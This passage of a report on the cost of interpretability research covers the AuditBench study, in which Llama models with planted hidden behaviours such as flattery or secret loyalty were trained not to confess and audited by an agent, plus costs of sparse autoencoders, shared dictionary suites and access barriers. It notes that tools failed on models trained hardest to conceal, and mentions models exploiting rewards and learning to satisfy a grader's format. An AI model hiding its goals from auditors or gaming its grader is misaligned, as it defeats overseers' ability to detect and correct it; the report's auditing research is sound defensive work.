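Auditing a model with a planted behaviour tests discovery more directly, because the organisers know the behaviour but the auditor doesn't. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. Half the models learned the behaviour from conversations that showed it, and half from documents that described it. The team then trained every model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

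An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model, wrote up to about 25,000 tokens and made ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most tests it had one other tool. It ran 16 times per model with each set of tools.

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Many raw text prompts, continued by the model | 58.0% |
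| Many simulated user messages, written by the model | 53.2% |
| Many answers whose opening words the tool supplies | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to activations. For each one, a second language model writes varied prompts, and the tool returns all the answers together. The SAE tool showed the agent the strongest features on 50 general prompts, after removing sets of features with no common theme. It helped little with any type of model. Activation oracles and one kind of steering vector were the best of the tools that use activations, and each beat chat alone on eight of the 14 behaviours.

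By the formulas used earlier, training a dictionary with 65,536 features on 8 billion tokens for a 70-billion-parameter model would cost about $2,400, nearly all of it for running the model. One dictionary could serve all 56 versions, but it would still have added almost no successes. The prompt-writing tools need no such preparation.

None of the tools was reliable on the hardest models. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, tools that use activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models given the stronger training, tools that had helped on easier models often made the agent perform worse. The prompt-writing tools also lost most of their advantage on models that had learned from conversations and received the stronger training. These models may be closer to one that conceals its goals well.

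These results don't rule out a better use of SAEs. General prompts may never activate a feature for a behaviour that appears only in special situations. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agent sometimes ignored a tool, failed to separate useful evidence from noise, or failed to turn good evidence into a correct guess. An experienced analyst might do better with the same features, but at $100 per hour their time could soon cost more than the dictionary.

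In an earlier auditing game, people looked for a hidden objective planted in a model. Marks, who worked on it, says that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to sparse autoencoders. Such a search takes little compute, but outside auditors often have no access to a developer's training data.

### Spreading the cost over many studies

Many research groups can use a published suite of dictionaries, including for questions its makers never considered. A suite that costs F dollars to build and is used in n studies costs F/n dollars per study. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned probe for a known concept and with simple activation directions for steering. They find a stronger case for an SAE when many studies can use the same features, or when the SAE has a demonstrated advantage in precision or cost.

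The following calculation is for a hypothetical suite covering all 32 layers of the example model, with 65,536 features per layer. It uses the compute and labelling prices from earlier sections and an assumed engineering time.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Running the model and training on 8 billion tokens | $2,000 |
| Writing 2.1 million descriptions | $400 |
| Checking every description by fuzzing | $14,300 |
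| Four weeks of engineering at $100 per hour | $16,000 |
| Total | $32,700 |

Over 10 studies, the suite costs $3,270 per study, and over 1,000 it costs about $33. Whether it saves money also depends on the alternative. Let c be the cost of answering a question with a cheap method, s the cost of searching the suite, and p the chance that the search gives a usable answer. If the search fails, the researcher still has to pay for the cheap method. The average saving per study is therefore pc − s, and the suite pays for itself after this many studies:

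n = F / (pc − s)

Suppose the cheap method takes five hours of human work ($500) and searching the suite takes two ($200). Compute is small enough to ignore.

| Chance of a usable answer | Average saving per study | Studies needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $300 | 109 |
| 80% | $200 | 164 |
| 50% | $50 | 654 |
| 40% or less | None | Never |

Success rates and human time affect this result most. Doubling the training compute would add only about 10 studies to the break-even point at an 80% success rate. If searches took three hours instead of two, the break-even point would double to 327 studies. Checking labels on only a small sample would save most of the $14,300, but worse labels could make searches slower and less successful.

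A researcher who can download a suite doesn't need to recover its original cost, because someone else has already paid it. In this example, the researcher saves money on average if more than 40% of searches succeed. The example model already has a public suite and published labels, so a quick search may be worth trying before collecting new examples.

Supervised methods can share their costs in the same way. Wu and colleagues have released collections of directions for 16,000 concepts, which would cost about $160 to reproduce at a cent per concept. Anyone can add a concept without retraining the rest. A dictionary therefore needs some other advantage, such as finding concepts that nobody thought to include in the collections.

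The formula also has to change for discovery, because a researcher can't estimate the cost of collecting examples of an unknown behaviour. The cheap method in the formula then becomes another way of searching, such as an agent that writes varied prompts. If this search finds the same problems for less money, the suite isn't worthwhile, however often it is reused. But the suite may be worth its full cost on the first use if it reveals even one serious problem that other searches miss.

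## How cost decides which safety questions are studied

A public suite saves money only for people who study the models it covers, and many interpretability researchers keep to small or well-covered models. This is partly because of the price of GPU time, which also limits some studies to short texts, a few layers or a simple yes-or-no answer. The choice of model seems to depend less on that price than on whether ready-made tools exist, how much engineering is needed and whether the developer has published the weights.

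### The models researchers choose

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues took 184 papers from a 2024 review of interpretability research and compared the largest open model in each by its MMLU score. In 60.6% of the papers published since February 2023, that model scored below 40%. Random guessing scores 25%, and the example model scores about 66%. More capable open models were available by then, so a lack of them can't fully explain the result. The count is now two years old, and the team estimated some missing scores from similar models.

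*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) is a newer and narrower review, covering 337 articles from before August 2025 on syntactic knowledge in language models. BERT, a Google model from 2018 with at most 340 million parameters, accounted for 30% of the results, and BERT and its variants together for 58%. These figures overstate how concentrated research is now, because they include years when BERT was among the best models available, and the review found that newer work uses a wider range of models.

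### The pull of public suites

Google released Gemma Scope, its set of dictionaries for Gemma 2, in July 2024, and researchers were still building on it in October 2026. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) tests a new training method on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and compares the resulting dictionaries with Gemma Scope's. The selected new dictionaries were trained on about 50 million tokens, while Gemma Scope's, which were free to use, were trained on at least 4 billion. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) uses Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B, all of which have public dictionaries.

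Research groups also build further tools for models that already have some. Neuronpedia's *Gemma-2-2B* page lists four releases by different groups between July 2024 and October 2025, including transcoders for circuit tracing. Its *Gemma-3-27B* page lists only Google's own suite, from December 2025. Other groups have had less time to work on the larger model, so its size may not explain the shorter list.

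A small team that needs dictionaries for a model without a suite has to train them itself. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026), a hackathon project on how models refuse dangerous biology questions, bases its main results on Gemma 2 and Gemma Scope. Google had no suite for the newer Gemma 4 at the time, so the team trained a dictionary for it from scratch. The team also trained its own dictionaries for Gemma 2, including one made on a laptop GPU with 4 GB of memory. That dictionary has 6,144 features, less than half the number in Gemma Scope's narrowest.

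Compute is a small part of what it takes to switch from a covered model to an uncovered one. Training and labeling one dictionary for the example model costs only about $24. It is harder to replace the existing labels, the chance to compare results and some confidence in the dictionary's quality. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses as its main dictionary the one that Neuronpedia provides explanations for.

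Training courses probably strengthen the habit. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* mentions that ARENA, a course for people entering AI safety research, will move its exercises from the first Gemma Scope to the second, which covers Gemma 3. Students who learn on Gemma 3 will find it easier to start their own projects on that model.

### Questions that cost pushes aside

The table lists the costs of several kinds of study under the assumptions used so far: dictionaries with 65,536 features, 8 billion training tokens and $3 per GPU-hour. The last row excludes the $15,000 transcoder that the graph requires.

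| Study | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One layer of the example model | 107 | $320 |
| All 32 layers | 660 | $2,000 |
| All 32 layers at 13 points in training, with separate dictionaries | 8,600 | $26,000 |
| The same 13 points, with one shared dictionary per layer | 660 | $2,000 |
| One layer of Llama 3.1 405B | 4,600 | $14,000 |
| Attribution graph for one 50,000-token transcript, example model | Up to 6,500 | Up to $20,000 |

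**Long reasoning and agent runs.** The example model can read a 50,000-token transcript in a few seconds, but the activations from all its layers take up 13 GB, about 65,000 times the size of the text. With 50 active features per token, a dictionary at a single layer produces 2.5 million feature activations for an analyst to consider. Attribution graphs scale far worse, because their computation grows with the square of the transcript's length.

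Cost is therefore a bigger obstacle to explaining the full causes of a model's behavior in a long transcript than to analyzing the transcript in simpler ways. Google's misuse probes, described in the section on monitoring, work on very long prompts, but they only give a score for a harm that the team chose in advance.

Goodfire used dictionary features from a single layer of Kimi K2 Thinking to steer the model's reasoning as it was being written. The company argues that prompts usually change a model's answer but not its reasoning, yet its post contains no measurements comparing prompts with steering.

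To study behaviour that appears only in the largest models, a researcher needs enough GPUs to hold one. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of memory at 16 bits, according to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, so holding it takes at least 14 H100s. The researcher also has to split the model across machines and get the experiment to run on the split model.

Goodfire's recording and the lie-detection test on Kimi-K2.5 show that a well-equipped team can study a model of this size. The recording covered only one layer, and the test used probes for a property the researchers already had labels for. Other teams plant a behaviour in a smaller model, as AuditBench did with Llama 3.3 70B. This shows whether a tool can find the planted behaviour, but not how the behaviour would arise on its own in a larger model.

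To find out when a model starts to flatter users or exploit its reward during training, a safety researcher could save the model at several points, called checkpoints, and train dictionaries for each. This multiplies the cost by the number of checkpoints, and the results are still hard to compare. Feature 500 in one dictionary has no relation to feature 500 in another. Many features also change with the random seed, so two dictionaries could differ greatly even if the model had not changed.

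Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) solved both problems in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning* by training one dictionary on activations pooled from all the checkpoints. Each feature then has the same direction at every checkpoint, and researchers can compare its average activation between them.

The team applied this to a model with 1.5 billion parameters during reinforcement learning on maths problems. Most of the change was in about ten features. The largest change in any feature's average activation was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27. The features that grew stronger mainly marked formatting, such as the start of a new step, while some that weakened concerned the content of the problem.

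Du and colleagues then added the strengthened features' directions to the original model. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the trained model. The share of correct answers in any format changed much less. Short training had mainly taught the model to present answers in a form the grader could read. Another 2,000 training steps improved the model's mathematics, raising the share of correct answers from 30.0% to 40.8%.

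The team got these results by using a small model, concentrating on one late layer and training the dictionary only on the last token of each prompt. A concept that appeared only at the final checkpoint would be in less than a tenth of the pooled data, so the dictionary might not learn it. The findings may not apply to the longer and more varied training of a large agent.

Google's first suite of sparse autoencoders covered only three of the 46 layers of Gemma 2 27B, so *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* could use only layers 10, 22 and 34.

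The second suite removed this limit for Gemma 3. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) analyses every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version. Its main analysis uses dictionaries with 16,384 features, which are likely to miss rarer concepts. Google also provided dictionaries with 262,000 features at every layer, but Google DeepMind advises people who trace circuits to consider the narrower ones, because the computation can grow very large.

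Mixture-of-experts models use only 2 to 15% of their parameters on each input, according to work cited in *RouterInterp* (2026). Besides dealing with the memory problem described earlier, researchers have to explain the router's choice of experts, because that choice is part of the computation.

*Qwen-Scope* includes two such models, with 30 and 35 billion parameters, each with about 3 billion active. Their activations have 2,048 numbers, half as many as the example model's, so they take half as much disk space to record. Some of the dictionaries have 64 times as many features as the activation has numbers, but they cover only the residual stream, which contains the experts' combined output and doesn't show which experts produced it.

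*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) studies the experts directly in 12 models and finds that short descriptions can capture what many of them do. This could save a lot of labelling, because a model with 48 layers and 128 experts per layer has 6,144 experts to describe, while dictionaries with 32,768 features per layer would have 1.6 million features. The descriptions of experts are coarser, though, and it doesn't claim that each expert has a single meaning. It also leaves out the largest models, such as DeepSeek-V3, because of limits on GPU memory and compute.

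### Developers and outsiders

Developers can use these methods on models whose internals nobody else can access, such as Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini. They have published few figures for staff time, and the clearest covers only the external testing of Anthropic's latest monitor.

Based on the compute figures in earlier sections, a rough estimate is that a developer with working software could finish the computation for an audit shortly before release in a day or two. Goodfire recorded activations in six hours on 80 GPUs. Training a dictionary with a million features on those activations would take about 190 GPU-hours, or a few hours on the same GPUs.

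Manual analysis would take longer. If the developer also had a transcoder, an analyst would need more than two working weeks to study 20 attribution graphs at 4.6 hours each. At the success rate reported for Claude 3.5 Haiku, about five of the graphs would give a satisfying explanation. Auditors on a tight schedule will therefore favour probes and steering for known concerns, for which they can prepare examples in advance.

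Without a model's weights, an outsider can only send prompts and read the answers. They can't record activations, run a probe, patch a component or add a steering vector. The best tools in AuditBench needed only prompts and answers, but they lost most of their advantage on some of the models trained hardest not to confess, where internal evidence would be most useful.

Outsiders can't check a developer's claims about what happens inside a closed model. They may face a milder version of this problem with open models. Alibaba's team trained the dictionaries in *Qwen-Scope* on its own pretraining data, so other researchers can test the dictionaries but can't repeat the training exactly.

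### Is compute the cause?

*The Expert Strikes Back* gives the most direct evidence that compute requirements limit which safety questions are studied, because it leaves out the largest models due to memory and compute limits. The requirements described above also make some studies impossible for a student with one GPU.

Compute explains much less about why researchers choose BERT or Gemma 2 2B. Many who use these models could run the example model on the same GPU. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* reports running Gemma 2 9B with a 131,000-feature encoder on one 48 GB GPU or two 24 GB GPUs. Graichen and colleagues attribute BERT's popularity to its early release, strong performance and suitability for many questions.

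If the price of computation were the main obstacle, researchers would run probes on large models, since probes are cheap, and limit only dictionaries to small ones. The lie-detection test on Kimi-K2.5 cost less than $4, but it needed 16 large GPUs at once and software that could record from them. Renting those GPUs for five minutes costs little, but someone first has to get the model running.

This supports Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' suspicion that engineering and infrastructure barriers are responsible. They have an interest in this explanation, since they built a service to remove those barriers. Repeating their survey would test it. If they are right, the share of papers on capable models should have risen as the tools improved.

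Outsiders don't study the internals of Claude or GPT-4 because the weights are closed. But anyone can download several models with hundreds of billions of parameters, so closed weights can't explain why researchers prefer models with 2 billion.

Doubts about the methods also influence what people study. In Graichen and colleagues' database, the number of probing studies on BERT-like models fell from 27 in 2022, when an influential critique of probing appeared, to 11 in 2023. Probing took no more compute or engineering work than before. The critique may explain only part of the drop, because researchers were also losing interest in BERT-like models.

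It is less clear why Google stopped at 1 billion parameters with its cross-layer transcoders. By the dense formula, training one for Gemma 3 27B with 16,384 features per layer would take about 5,900 GPU-hours, or $18,000, and its weights and training state would need about 36 H100s. A version with 262,000 features per layer would need 16 times as much compute and memory. Google DeepMind says the suite involved 110 petabytes of data, which would cost about $2.2 million a month to store at the price used earlier. Even so, a company of Google's size could have afforded the smaller version. Google had already reduced its fundamental research on SAEs, and doubts about the benefit may have mattered as much as the cost.

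In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) raise the same doubt about the whole field. They say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the crucial failures that behavioural tests miss. A researcher who shares this doubt has good reason not to spend $14,000 on one layer of a very large model.

Small models are also a good place to start. Goodfire could check circuit tracing on GPT-2 small against a known answer. It is also practical to run several random seeds and many controls on a small model. Anthropic began its work on dictionaries in 2023 with a one-layer model that had 512 neurons, and applied them to Claude 3 Sonnet a year later. Google has Gemini, but it ran the safety test behind its reassessment on Gemma 2 9B.

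The evidence is consistent with each of these causes limiting different work. GPU time limits work with the most detailed methods and the largest models. Engineering work and existing tools keep researchers on familiar models even when they could afford somewhat larger ones. Beyond those models, closed weights exclude outsiders regardless of their budget.

### Do results from small models carry over?

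Starting with small models is efficient only if some of what researchers learn applies to larger ones. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) describe the universality hypothesis, that similar networks trained on similar data develop similar circuits. They write that understanding language models would be practically hopeless otherwise, because every network could do each task in its own way. Their argument gives researchers a reason to hope the hypothesis is true but doesn't provide evidence for it.

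Methods have carried over best to larger models. Dictionaries, probes and steering vectors all work on models with hundreds of billions of parameters or more, although the details need adjusting. According to Goodfire, a useful dictionary takes tens of millions of tokens for a small model but billions for Kimi K2 Thinking.

Some findings also hold across model sizes. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* examines whether a feature's label still fits when a text changes language, script or wording. The relative effects of these changes followed the same pattern in Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The broad pattern also appeared in Llama-3.1-8B, which has a different design and dictionaries from another team. This is good evidence that one property of labels holds over a 27-fold range of sizes, though all these models are far smaller than the largest ones in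 use.

Specific steering settings transfer poorly between model sizes, as Jin and colleagues showed in tests on two sizes of Gemma 2. A strength or layer that works on a small model is at most a starting point for finding one that works on a larger model.

A failure on a small model can mislead too. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses dictionary features to find patterns in collections of documents. Its dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B did notably worse than those for Llama. In one test, the researchers planted patterns in 10 of 1,000 documents. They found none of them with a Gemma dictionary of 16,000 features, probably because it often lacked the relevant features, but found some with a dictionary of 65,000.

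For searching documents, dictionary width mattered more than model size. Narrow dictionaries, with 16,000 features, performed about equally well on Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. A team that tested only a narrow dictionary on the smaller model could easily have blamed the model for weak results.

Some questions can't be studied on small models because those models don't show the behaviour. In other cases, papers predict that small-model results will carry over to larger models. *The Expert Strikes Back* predicts that its findings will hold for DeepSeek-V3 because that model activates a similar share of its experts. This is plausible, but nobody can confirm it without running the larger model.

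Where suites of dictionaries cover several sizes of a model, checking whether a finding holds across those sizes takes very little compute. Running 10 million tokens through the 1-, 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 and computing the features of one narrow dictionary at every layer costs about $2. Cost is therefore little reason for researchers who find something in the 1-billion-parameter model not to test it in the larger ones.

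### Ways to widen access

Shared suites of trained dictionaries have the best-documented effect. They let outside researchers analyse every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model without storing 110 petabytes of data or training their own dictionaries. But they cover only the models their makers choose, and are often released long after the model. They may also concentrate research further on the same few models. A suite for a large mixture-of-experts model would let researchers study more new questions than another suite for Gemma 2 2B.

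Researchers with remote access to a model do not need to own large GPUs. NDIF ran a pilot with Llama 3.1 405B, which needs at least 11 H100s to hold its weights at 16 bits.

NDIF doesn't provide access to closed models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say companies could run the same kind of service for their own models while keeping the parameters secret, and encourage them to do so. This is technically plausible because the experiment runs on the company's machines, which return only the requested results. The company would still have to decide which internal values to release.

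Compute grants help most with medium-sized projects. At $3 per GPU-hour, a $10,000 grant pays for about 3,300 GPU-hours. That is enough to train dictionaries for every layer of five models the size of the example, but not for a single layer of Llama 3.1 405B. A shared service such as NDIF, which runs mainly on a national supercomputing centre's machines, can support more research with the same money. It is harder to establish how much individual grants change which models researchers choose.

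Coding agents could reduce the engineering work, which may be the larger obstacle for many teams. Some researchers already use them. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* discloses that AI agents helped with ideas, code and writing, and that its authors reviewed the contributions and checked the numbers. The disclosure doesn't estimate the time saved, and the study used only Gemma 2 and Llama-3.1-8B.

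A harder test would be having an agent adapt an inference server to a new trillion-parameter model. Recording errors often produce no warning, so someone would have to check the agent's work against a trusted program, which needs enough GPUs to load the same model. If agents cut four weeks of engineering to one, the team would save $12,000 at $100 per hour, nearly the price of a dictionary for one layer of Llama 3.1 405B.
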